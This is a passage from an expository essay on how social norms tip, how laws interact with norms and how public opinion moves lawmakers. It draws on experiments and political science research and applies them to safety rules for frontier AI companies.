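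Kuran used this to explain the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and of the communist governments of eastern Europe ten years later. Ross and Wang think it may also fit the rapid growth of support for same-sex marriage. They distinguish it from pluralistic ignorance, which originally meant mistaken beliefs about how other people behave. Those mistakes usually fade as better information spreads, unless one trusted source reaches nearly everyone at once. Among American college students, for example, binge drinking and exaggerated beliefs about how common it was had both declined slowly by 2018, but neither had gone away.

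Both conditions make sudden change hard to foresee, because an outsider sees the same public conformity whether people are sincere, mistaken or afraid. Some people who repeat an opinion for long enough also come to believe it, and then they have no hidden opposition left to reveal. Secret ballots and anonymous surveys reveal some of what people conceal. An open letter from AI company employees does too, if enough of them sign their names.

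In Granovetter's model, a crowd can go from one rioter to a hundred without anyone having hidden their views. This weakens Kuran's inference that a fast change is a sign that many people had been hiding theirs. To show that people were falsifying their preferences, a researcher would need evidence of their private views from before the change.

### What happened in experiments

Researchers cannot easily vary the size of a determined minority in a real society. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did so online in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative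 name, and varied their share of the group between about 15% and 35%.

Committed minorities that made up less than 25% of their group failed to get the others to adopt a new name. The largest of these minorities was 21% of its group, and by the final round, only 6% of the ordinary members on average were using the new name. In all five groups where the minority made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other members switched. In one comparison, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

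Centola and colleagues do not expect the tipping point of a quarter to be universal, and in their model the critical share rises if people remember more of their past encounters. Earlier theories and observations had suggested critical shares from 10% to 40%. The experiment is weaker evidence for an exact threshold than for the claims that a tipping point can exist and that a campaign just short of one can look like a complete failure.

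The minority in that experiment never gave up, regardless of the consequences. *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021), studies what happens without such a minority. Groups chose repeatedly between two options, with a penalty for members who failed to match the others. The payoffs gradually shifted until the group would have been better off abandoning the option it had started with. Many groups kept it anyway, since anyone who switched early would be penalized. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would change. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and bad norms persisted. Most groups did change when the researchers gave members a shared understanding of what they would gain by changing. The people who switched first tended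 to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, respondents perceived more support for same-sex marriage among other Americans, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate experiment before the ruling, telling people that a favourable decision was likely changed both their perception of others' support and their own attitudes. The survey results suggest that an institution can change what people think others believe without first persuading them, though the survey cannot rule out that other news from the same weeks caused the change. It also measured perceptions, which would still have to affect what people do.

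### From the laboratory to companies

Players in the naming game wanted to match each other and didn't care which name won, so they lost nothing by switching once the others had. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, and their interests conflict. As in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company may gain most if its rivals accept a rule and it does not. The naming experiment applies to such companies only if something else, such as customers, staff or a regulator, has already made it worthwhile to accept the rule when others do.

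Even when the stakes are high, a company's decision to accept a safety rule can depend on how many of its rivals have accepted it. Suppose that accepting a testing rule costs a company $200 million in delayed sales if it does so alone, and $45 million less for each of its four rivals that also accepts. Once three rivals have accepted, the cost is $65 million. If acceptance brings $70 million in benefits from easier hiring and more trusting customers, the company will accept at that point, so its threshold is three rivals. If engineers come to care more about testing and the benefit rises to $120 million, the threshold falls to two. If the benefit is below $20 million, the company will refuse even after all four rivals have accepted.

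The percentages from the naming game also transfer poorly to a small group of companies. A quarter of five companies is not a whole number, and rivals are not interchangeable. In one of Granovetter's extensions, people give their friends more weight than strangers. In his example, a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters and he counts each friend twice, he reacts as though 52.5% had joined, so he joins. A developer might similarly ignore three small companies and react only to its closest competitor.

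The results fit the people inside the companies better. Thousands of engineers and researchers work in frontier AI. They meet repeatedly, change employers and care what their peers think, so a norm could spread among them much as it did in the experiments. Whether it would then bind their employers depends on how much the companies need them, because an executive has little reason to fear the disapproval of an engineer the company can easily replace.

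### Norms among governments

International norms also spread among a few powerful actors with a lot at stake. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs, people who think an accepted practice is wrong, try to persuade governments to change it. If enough governments adopt the norm, others join in a cascade, partly for reputation and esteem, even without much pressure at home. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm routinely and hardly anyone debates it.

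Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. By their account, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and more than 120 joined the treaty that December. They also stressed that some states matter much more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For land mines, these included states that made the weapons. A third of the world's governments could endorse a testing norm for frontier AI without any of them hosting a leading developer.

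Many norms never get past the first stage, and Finnemore and Sikkink did not treat the sequence as inevitable. Norm entrepreneurs are easier to identify once they have succeeded, so the model describes successful norms better than it predicts which new ones will succeed. The third-of-states figure, like the 25% in the naming game, comes from particular cases, and the share actually needed depends on everyone's thresholds.

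One person rarely starts a cascade alone. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that an individual acting alone cannot change the norms that govern how strangers treat one another, but that deliberate collective action can. This is mostly consistent with the threshold model, in which the first rioter matters only because someone else is ready to be second. Someone trying to change a norm may therefore achieve more by finding and organising the next few people than by acting alone to set an example.

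### Pushing a norm past its tipping point

Governments can try to start a cascade on purpose. In *Social norms as solutions*, Karine Nyborg and colleagues (2016) asked when policy can turn a harmful pattern of behaviour into a beneficial one that sustains itself. They considered whether a tipping point is likely to exist, whether policy could create one if not, and whether policy could push people past it.

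The five companies with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 already have a tipping point, but only A accepts the testing rule. Suppose a government pays B to accept it for one year. C then joins because two others have accepted, followed by D and then E. When the payment ends, four other companies accept the rule and B needs only two, so it stays. The temporary policy produces a lasting change because B's preferences depend on what the others do. If B had wanted to skip the tests whatever its rivals did, it would have stopped testing when the payment ended.

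Where no tipping point exists, a government can sometimes create one by making conduct visible, because esteem and the fear of standing out have little effect on behaviour that nobody can see. California's frontier AI law makes some of developers' conduct visible by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so that engineers and customers can compare them. People can then approve or disapprove of the frameworks, though publication doesn't make them care. A binding rule may also change what people think is normal, apart from the effect of its penalties.

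Baronchelli (2023) argues in *Shaping New Norms for AI* that AI develops much faster than norms usually form. He considers norms that come from formal authorities, from informal institutions and from people acting without central direction. Norms of the last kind seem the most likely to form too late, because people have to see others comply before they expect compliance, and the practice may be obsolete by then. The campaign against land mines took about five years from the founding of its international coalition to the treaty, and land mines barely changed in that time. AI developers may replace their leading models several times while people are still working out what to expect of one another.

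The difficulty is worst for norms about particular techniques. Researchers may agree to run a certain test on every new model and find a year later that every model passes it. But a norm that developers let outsiders examine a model before release can last even if the tests change many times, and each new release gives people another chance to see who complies.

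## What happens when a law is stricter than the norm around it?

A legislature can pass a demanding rule before a norm has formed, but enforcement then depends on people who may disagree with the rule. Inspectors have to open cases, prosecutors have to bring them, and employees or business partners have to report what they see. If most of these people think the conduct is acceptable, punishment becomes less likely, and the law may even strengthen the norm it was meant to change. But a law can also lead people to expect one another to behave as it requires.

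### Officials who think the law goes too far

In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the American legal scholar Dan Kahan tried to explain why tougher laws against date rape and domestic violence sometimes achieved little. Police officers, prosecutors and jurors who thought the conduct less serious than the legislature did were reluctant to arrest, charge and convict. Becker had already noticed that severe penalties can make convictions less likely. Kahan added that the public sees officials decline to enforce the law and concludes that the conduct can't be so bad. He called this the problem of "sticky norms".

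His remedy was to begin with mild penalties. Suppose ten prosecutors think an offence deserves one, two, three and so on up to ten months in prison. Each will, out of duty, enforce a law up to three months harsher than she thinks right. Only two will enforce a 12-month sentence, but all ten will enforce a four-month one. If watching colleagues bring these cases then leads each prosecutor to think the offence deserves two more months than before, the legislature can raise the sentence to six months and all ten will still enforce it.

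The last step is the least certain, because prosecutors might enforce the mild law for decades without changing their minds. Kahan relied on case histories and did not compare places that tightened their laws suddenly with similar places that did so gradually. A mild law also gives victims less protection in the meantime. Druzin (2022) warns in *The Limits of Law as an Instrument of Normative Change* that harmful norms, including ones that encourage domestic violence and corruption, can persist indefinitely.

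Frontier AI laws have far fewer enforcers than criminal laws do. In New York, only the attorney general's office can enforce the RAISE Act, so an election could make the state much more or less willing to bring cases even if the norm among developers stayed the same.

### Partners who will not report

Officials also need information. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) presents a model in which much of this information comes from people who deal with the law-breaker. Each person works with a partner and chooses how much to engage in some harmful behaviour, such as hiding business from the tax authorities. People differ in how much of the behaviour they would like, but they lose out if their level is very different from their partner's, and everyone suffers from the total harm. The law sets a maximum, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and has to come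 down to it.

A person who obeys the law has two reasons to report a partner who breaks it. Reporting brings the partner's behaviour closer to her own and reduces total harm. A law-breaker has less reason to report. As the two economists explain on VoxEU, he is already better matched with other law-breakers, and he may fear that a report would lead the authorities to audit him too. The chance of punishment therefore depends on how many people obey, and each person's decision to obey depends on how many others she expects to do the same.

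A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 firms would like to discharge 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 tonnes of waste. Each tonne above the legal limit is worth $1,000 to a firm, and the fine is $60,000. Audits catch 10% of law-breakers, and the authorities catch the rest only if their partners obey the law and report them. If s is the share of firms that obey, the chance of punishment is

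p = 0.1 + 0.9s

A firm obeys unless its gain exceeds the expected penalty, p × $60,000.

| Legal limit | Firms that obey | Chance of punishment for a law-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes | 100% | 100% |
| 30 tonnes | 78% | 80% |
| 20 tonnes | 57% | 61% |
| 10 tonnes | 35% | 41% |

At a limit of 10 tonnes, 70% of firms would obey if the chance of punishment stayed at 100%. Only 35% do, because every firm that starts breaking the law also stops reporting others, which lowers the chance of punishment.

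Now suppose the legislature sets the limit at 40 tonnes and waits. All the firms obey, so a firm that would once have liked to discharge 100 tonnes now has only partners that discharge 40 or less. Because a firm does worse when its discharge differs from its partners', this firm comes to want to discharge less. If the amounts that firms would like to discharge eventually range only from 1 to 70 tonnes, the legislature can cut the limit to 10 and every firm will still obey. By lowering the limit gradually, the legislature reaches the same limit without losing the informants.

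Acemoglu and Jackson similarly find, in a version of their model that runs over time, that laws in strong conflict with norms may backfire and that gradual tightening can work better. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* also finds that higher fines reduce the number of law-breakers but lead the remaining ones to break the law by more, because they adjust their behaviour to suit one another.

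The model can apply to whistleblowing inside an AI company. Suppose an engineer learns that another team released a model without a legally required test. If the law demands far more testing than most teams do, she has probably skipped tests herself, and an investigation might expose her. If the law requires only what most teams already do, she has nothing to hide and is more likely to disapprove of the other team. More employees should therefore report violations when the law is close to current practice.

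But the people in the model have partners who are their equals, whereas the engineer's employer controls her pay and can damage her career. The law also binds the company, not her, so she may fear dismissal more than a fine. California's whistleblower protections could ease that fear even if the norm stayed the same.

A company also has many possible informants, while each firm in the model has one partner. If 200 employees know about a skipped test and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A strict law could then be enforced even if most staff dislike it. The figure would be much lower if the employees influenced one another, for example because they all thought reporting was disloyal.

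### How reputation changes the effect of a fine

People who break a rule risk their reputation as well as a fine. In an analysis that first circulated in 2011, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, worked out when these two pressures reinforce each other. In a simplified form of their model, someone complies if

v + y + R > c

where v is how much she cares about the benefit to others, y is the fine she avoids, R is what compliance does for her reputation, and c is its cost. Nobody else can see v, so people infer it from her conduct. R is therefore larger when those who comply care much more, on average, than those who don't.

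Suppose ten companies score 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10 out of ten for their concern about safety, and the most concerned comply first.

| Companies that comply | Average concern of those that comply | Average concern of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A company's reputation gives it less reason to comply when half of companies do, because its choice then reveals much less about it. Reputation matters more when the company would be the only one to comply, which looks admirable, or the only one to refuse, which looks terrible.

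Whether a fine strengthens or weakens this pressure depends on how many companies comply already. If most do, a fine that persuades another makes the remaining ones look worse, so the social pressure on them grows. If few do, the fine brings in companies that care less, and complying earns less admiration. In the model, the effect of a fine is multiplied by

1 / (1 + R′)

where R′ is the change in R when the least concerned company that complies has a score one point higher. If R′ is −0.5, as it might be when compliance is common, a fine has as much effect as one twice its size would have without reputation. If R′ is 0.5, it has only two-thirds of the effect. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that incentives should usually be strongest when compliance is neither rare nor nearly universal, because social pressure is weakest there.

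A British tax provides some evidence that a law can damage a norm. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in England and Wales, where evasion had been about 3%. In 1990 the government replaced a tax based on property with a very unpopular poll tax, and evasion rose to about 15%. The property-based system returned in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009. Areas where evasion had risen most under the poll tax remained less compliant afterwards. The researchers controlled for many economic and political differences between areas, so these are less likely to explain the pattern.

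In *Sanctions by Social Norms and the Law*, Zasu (2007) asked whether law and social pressure are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a government can save the cost of enforcement wherever a norm already works, but if they are complements, using both works better than relying on the norm alone.

Tsuneki and Zasu (2010), in *On the Complementarity between Law and Social Norm*, found that law and social norms can be either complements or substitutes. They modelled a community and a government that can both penalize a nuisance such as noise. When both know how much harm the noise does and want to minimize the total cost, the one with lower enforcement costs does all the enforcing. The other adds nothing, so law and norms are substitutes in this case.

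Legal and social penalties can become complements if the community underrates the harm. Suppose an hour of noise does $100 of harm but neighbours think it does $60, and each dollar of legal penalty costs 50 cents more to enforce than a dollar of social penalty. Under Tsuneki and Zasu's equations, the neighbours then impose a social penalty worth $40 and the government adds a legal penalty of $40. The government has to rely on legal penalties alone if the neighbours put the harm below $50, and it leaves enforcement to them if they put it above about $67. Engineers at an AI company might similarly underrate a risk that falls mostly on outsiders, and legal penalties would then need to supplement their disapproval.

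*The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (Kube and Traxler, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants punished others less when there were mild legal sanctions. Compliance still rose, and the total cost of enforcement fell. A law can therefore be worth having even if it replaces part of a norm.

### A fine that increased lateness

The best-known evidence that a fine can weaken a duty comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten private centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, adding the fine to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. They dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The other four centres never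 had one.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled at the centres with the fine, from about 5% of all pick-ups to about 11%, and stayed at that level after the fine ended. A general trend is unlikely to explain the increase, because the centres with the fine were chosen at random and the figures at the other four held steady.

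Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that a norm broke down. Parents may have seen the teacher who waited with their child as doing them a favour they should not exploit, but once there was a charge, they could buy extra care without guilt. The second explanation does not require a norm to have broken down. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some feared that the centre might exclude their child. They could then infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

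The result does not show that fines usually backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. Later online survey experiments described a day-care fine and a tax penalty, and respondents said each would make them more compliant. This effect disappeared when the fine or penalty was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behavior of parents in Haifa, but these answers do not support a general rule that fines displace people's sense of duty.

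A fine in a French town had the opposite effect from the one in Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began to fine late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

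Any of these features might explain the difference from Haifa. The town introduced all of them together at every centre, so there is no way to tell from the figures which one mattered or whether lateness would have fallen anyway. Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups. The possibility of exclusion is especially interesting because it kept parents from concluding that a fine was the worst that could happen.

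A $1 million fine for failing to report a safety incident could similarly show a large AI developer that not reporting has a known price it can afford. But the developer's lawyers probably already estimate what legal risks would cost, so the company may have less sense of duty to lose than a parent who keeps a tired teacher waiting. The staff who decide what to report seem more likely to lose that sense of duty, if they come to see a missed report as a business expense.

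### Obeying an authority people accept

People may obey a law they dislike because they think the authority behind it has a right to make rules. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate said they obeyed the law more often, and this belief mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of an authority depended heavily on whether its procedures seemed fair, even when a decision went against them.

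Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. But military records are consistent with Tyler's findings. In Chen's study of British Army soldiers in the First World War, cited by Bénabou and Tirole, executing deserters did much less to prevent absences among Irish soldiers, who identified less with the army, than among British ones, and in some cases may even have increased absences.

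Legitimacy could let a legislature exceed the norm by more than Kahan's argument suggests. An executive who thinks a testing requirement is excessive may still comply if she trusts the regulator to listen to evidence and apply the rule equally to her rivals. She has less reason to comply if she thinks a competitor wrote the rule.

Giving people a say may also help by changing what they expect others to do. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, participants could contribute to a common fund, and the penalty for not contributing was too small to deter anyone. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the participants had voted for it. The vote might have made the penalty seem more legitimate. Participants also learned from the vote that others favoured the penalty and would probably contribute, and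 these expectations largely explained how much people gave.

### Laws that help to create a norm

A statute, like a vote, might change what people expect of one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that a law states which conduct a community approves of, and that this can change norms even when officials rarely enforce it. One of his examples was the duty to clean up after a dog. A by-law gives other park users a reason to complain, and an owner who expects complaints may comply without meeting a warden. The expressive effect of law is this change in beliefs about what is approved or normal, apart from any penalty.

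McAdams explained in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) how a law can change behaviour without changing what anyone values. Sometimes people mainly want to coordinate. Two drivers who meet at a junction both want to avoid a crash, so a give-way sign is useful to both, even with no police officer nearby. Two AI companies might be in a similar position if each would run a safety test as long as its rival did. A statute requiring the test would give each a reason to expect the other to run it. That expectation would not help if each preferred to skip the test whatever its rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

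People may also take a new law as evidence that the conduct it restricts is less acceptable than they had thought, because legislators usually know something about what voters approve of. This could correct pluralistic ignorance, much as the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed what Americans believed about one another's views. A law passed by a narrow majority or under pressure from one industry would be weaker evidence.

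The dog-mess example doesn't show whether the by-laws or the change in norms came first. Bilz and Nadler point out that cities may have passed the by-laws because owners' norms had already shifted, and they think the influence probably runs both ways. In *The Oxford Handbook of Behavioral Economics and the Law*, they raise a similar issue about sexual harassment. Americans' expectations about how employers may treat them changed greatly in the three decades after courts began to recognise harassment as a form of discrimination. Bilz and Nadler think the law arguably helped cause this, but many other things changed over the same period.

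Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) separated the law's effect from that of earlier norms by looking at judgements around legal limits. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079% is practically as dangerous as one at 0.081%, so without a law people should judge the two almost identically. If the legal limit is 0.08% and judgements change suddenly at exactly that level, the change must come from the law. Their experiments with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China showed that laws can cause such changes in what people consider socially appropriate. The experiments measured judgements, so they do not show how far conduct changes as a result.

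Britain's COVID-19 lockdown provides some evidence on conduct. Galbiati and colleagues, whose research Bénabou and Tirole discuss, found that the share of people who thought most others approved of social distancing rose substantially after the government introduced its measures. This change in beliefs was associated with less travel, but the weakly enforced rules themselves were not. Fear of the disease was also spreading, so the size of the law's own effect is uncertain.

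### When to expect each effect

A strict law is most likely to fail when its enforcement depends on the people who reject it. A police officer can see an unbelted driver, but a secret sale of alcohol under Prohibition was hard to detect unless someone reported it. Smoke-free laws fall between the two, since anyone in the room can see a smoker but somebody has to object. Outsiders can easily check whether a frontier AI company follows a rule about public releases, but enforcing a rule about models it uses only internally depends much more on its staff, and so on their norms.

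The effect of a harsh penalty also depends on what people learn from it. Bénabou and Tirole consider a lawmaker who knows something the public doesn't. If she knows how willing people are to comply, the public will take a harsh penalty as a sign that many are unwilling, which weakens the norm, so she should choose a milder penalty than she otherwise would. If she knows how much harm the conduct does, people will take a harsh penalty as a sign that the harm is serious. That gives them more reason to comply, so she should choose a harsher penalty than she otherwise would.

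Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele found in an experiment, which Bénabou and Tirole also describe, that sanctions can discourage people by suggesting that others aren't cooperating. Pairs of players did best if both worked hard. When the experimenters imposed sanctions for shirking, effort rose. But when a third person chose to impose them after watching an earlier round, players who had worked hard took this as a sign that their partner had not, and worked less. If a heavy fine for AI developers follows a published investigation of a dangerous model, people will probably learn about the danger. But if the fine follows reports that most companies ignore a voluntary promise, each company may conclude that the others will cheat.

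The legal standard can also determine how much reputation is at stake. *Social Norms and Legal Design* compares strict liability with rules that penalize only those at fault. Fault-based rules tend to make better use of people's concern for their reputation, presumably because a finding of fault reveals more about someone than the fact that harm occurred. In that model, if the penalty is a fine, fault is inexpensive enough to assess, and convictions would be rare, the best rule is fault-based and matches the existing norm. If convictions would be common, strict liability is better. When the punishment isn't a fine, or when stigma itself harms society, the best standard may be harsher or more lenient than the norm.

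## When does public opinion move lawmakers?

A law can't change what people expect of one another until a legislature passes it. Legislators who want to be re-elected have a reason to do what voters want, so a large enough change in attitudes should eventually change the law. Political scientists have tested this idea by comparing thousands of poll questions with what governments did next, and they disagree about how closely policy follows opinion.

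### How often policy follows opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined American polls from 1935 to 1979 and found 357 cases in which opinion on a policy had shifted significantly. By about a year later, the policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. In nearly all the rest, it had not changed.

A common summary of this result, that policy follows opinion two-thirds of the time, leaves out the cases in which policy stayed the same, which are failures for anyone who wants a new law. Also, about half of the policies that changed would have moved in the same direction as opinion by chance. Policy matched opinion more closely when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient, meaning that it mattered to people when they voted or acted.

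Page and Shapiro thought that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American government is responsive throughout. The order of events can also mislead. If a president spends a year persuading the public to support a bill he has already chosen, public opinion will change before the law does, even though he initiated both changes.

In a 2003 review of published research, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests he counted. The effect was stronger on salient issues and remained when researchers accounted for interest groups. But most of these studies began with poll questions, and pollsters tend to ask about subjects that are already in the news. For a later book on Congress, Burstein drew a random sample of policy proposals instead, and his results supported the view that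 opinion does not influence policy on every issue. *Democracy's Denominator* began with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found little or no relationship between public opinion and what the government did. The strong results may therefore apply mainly to the minority of issues that the public has noticed.

Other researchers ask whether policy matches majority opinion at a given moment. According to *Responding to whom?*, Lax and Phillips found that policy in the American states matched it only about half the time, and a similar European study found a match 63% of the time.

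### Whether average citizens have any influence

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known challenge to the idea that voters get their way. In 1983, Page had found considerable agreement between opinion and policy. For each of 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with median incomes and those at the 90th income percentile, recorded which interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

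Gilens and Page found that the views of median earners predicted policy when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added affluent people and interest groups to the model, the coefficient for median earners fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only because affluent people happen to want it too.

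*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) examines the 185 cases in which median earners and the affluent were on opposite sides. Median earners got the outcome they preferred in 47% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent nearly always win, though median earners more often preferred the status quo, and proposals for change usually fail regardless of who opposes them.

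Bashir also ran a simulation to show that the original method could miss a substantial influence of median earners because the two groups' views are so similar. This part of his critique is weaker, because he kept only about 5% of the datasets he generated, and his selection favoured those with a weak link between median earners' views and policy. Without that selection and one other step, the method rarely missed a substantial influence.

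Gilens's earlier work considered only policies on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. In a newer criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that this restriction created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset disappears when the parts are combined.

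| Policy | Support among low earners | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The chance of adoption rises with low earners' support both within A and B, which the affluent like more than low earners do, and within C and D, which the affluent like less. The relationship disappears across all four policies together, where the chance is 40% when either 30% or 70% of low earners are in favour, and averages 40% when half are. Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. Once he allowed for the higher chance of adoption when the affluent were keener than low earners, the estimated response to the two groups was almost the same.

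The table also shows why this does not prove that the groups have equal influence. Legislators who paid attention only to the affluent would produce exactly these numbers, because the chance of adoption rises by 10 points whenever affluent support rises by 20. The same numbers would result if legislators gave both groups equal weight and something else added 10 points to the chance of any policy that the affluent supported more than the other group did. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) made a similar point to Enns and asked whether such a boost was so different from what Gilens had claimed. Enns replied that legislators could hardly be reacting to the gap between groups, since they don't have the data, and that something else must explain the boost.

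Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether one income group has more influence than another. The data also lack information on the very rich, since a family at the 90th percentile earned only about $155,000 in 2022. When Enns treated the public as a single group, he found that policy reflected its preferences, even after allowing for business and other interest groups. The claim that average citizens have no influence is therefore poorly supported, but nobody has shown that they have as much as the affluent. Whose views count may also change with elections. Grossmann's *Which groups win policy under each party?* discusses research by Markarian, Hacker and colleagues (2025) in which different groups get the policies they support under Democrats and Republicans.

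This dispute matters less for a safety rule that people at every income level favour. Using Gilens and Page's data, Bashir found that the government adopted 47% of the changes that at least 80% of median earners supported and 52% of those that at least 80% of affluent people supported, compared with 23% of the changes that neither group favoured. Changes with overwhelming support were therefore about twice as likely to be adopted, but around half of them still failed.

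### Why a popular proposal can fail

A person can tell a pollster that she supports a rule without letting it affect her vote. Suppose that 70,000 of the 100,000 voters in a district favour a bill and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the bill gains 700 votes and loses 1,000. *Who Leads?*, a study of how legislators and the public influence each other's priorities, cites this electoral risk as the reason to expect legislators to respond more on salient issues. *Testing theories of policy growth* notes that parties also sometimes underestimate voters' concerns, or stress other issues because of ideology or competition with rivals.

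Salience is harder to measure than support. Pollsters often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, but people may stop naming an issue because they think the government is handling it well, even if it still matters to them.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many, and used this to explain why the people who want a rule may also be poorly organised.

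| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Old-age pensions |
| Many | Few | Client politics | A subsidy for one industry |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with employers against unions |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Pollution limits |

Safety rules for a handful of companies usually belong in the last row. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and give 200 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The total benefit is twice the cost, but each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while few people would give up an afternoon to lobby for $10.

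Wilson called this kind of politics "entrepreneurial" because it depends on someone acting for people who are not organised, such as a campaigner, a journalist or an ambitious legislator. He pointed out that the United States had passed many such laws in the 1960s and 1970s, so concentrated opposition does not always win. The entrepreneur can make the issue more prominent and open opposition embarrassing. The companies may also disagree, since a firm that already takes the precaution might welcome a law that makes its rivals pay for it too.

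A bill's opponents have another advantage because they need to win only once. A federal bill in the United States normally has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then get the president's signature. Each point where someone can stop the bill is called a veto point. A bill with a 70% chance of passing each of five veto points would become law only about 17% of the time, if the chances were independent.

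Supporters may also disagree about what the law should require. Imagine 70 of 100 legislators want to regulate a dangerous product, but 30 of them want licences, 25 want compulsory tests and 15 want to make companies pay for any harm. If each camp would rather wait than accept another camp's plan, every bill fails, even though most legislators want regulation. Polls don't rule out the same problem for AI. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Queensland, 67% of Americans said AI regulation was necessary, 60% agreed with regulation by government and industry together, and 53% thought government and existing regulators should do it.

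The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that cites those figures, argues in *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) that majorities often favour a policy years before politicians take it up. Its examples are marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance. Congress has enacted none of the three, although many states have legalised marijuana, so the examples are discouraging for anyone waiting for a federal statute. The group itself says that turning opinion into political demands takes time and effort.

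### How an opening appears

Long periods without legislation sometimes end abruptly. The political scientist John Kingdon studied why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent processes: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out possible policies, and politics changes through elections, campaigns and shifts in what he called the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to connect all three.

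Kingdon's account implies that public concern can fail to produce a law if it comes before anyone has drafted a workable rule, because the window for passing one may close while specialists are still arguing. A finished proposal can also wait years until an event or an election makes legislators want it. The theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because a window is easiest to recognise after a law has passed.

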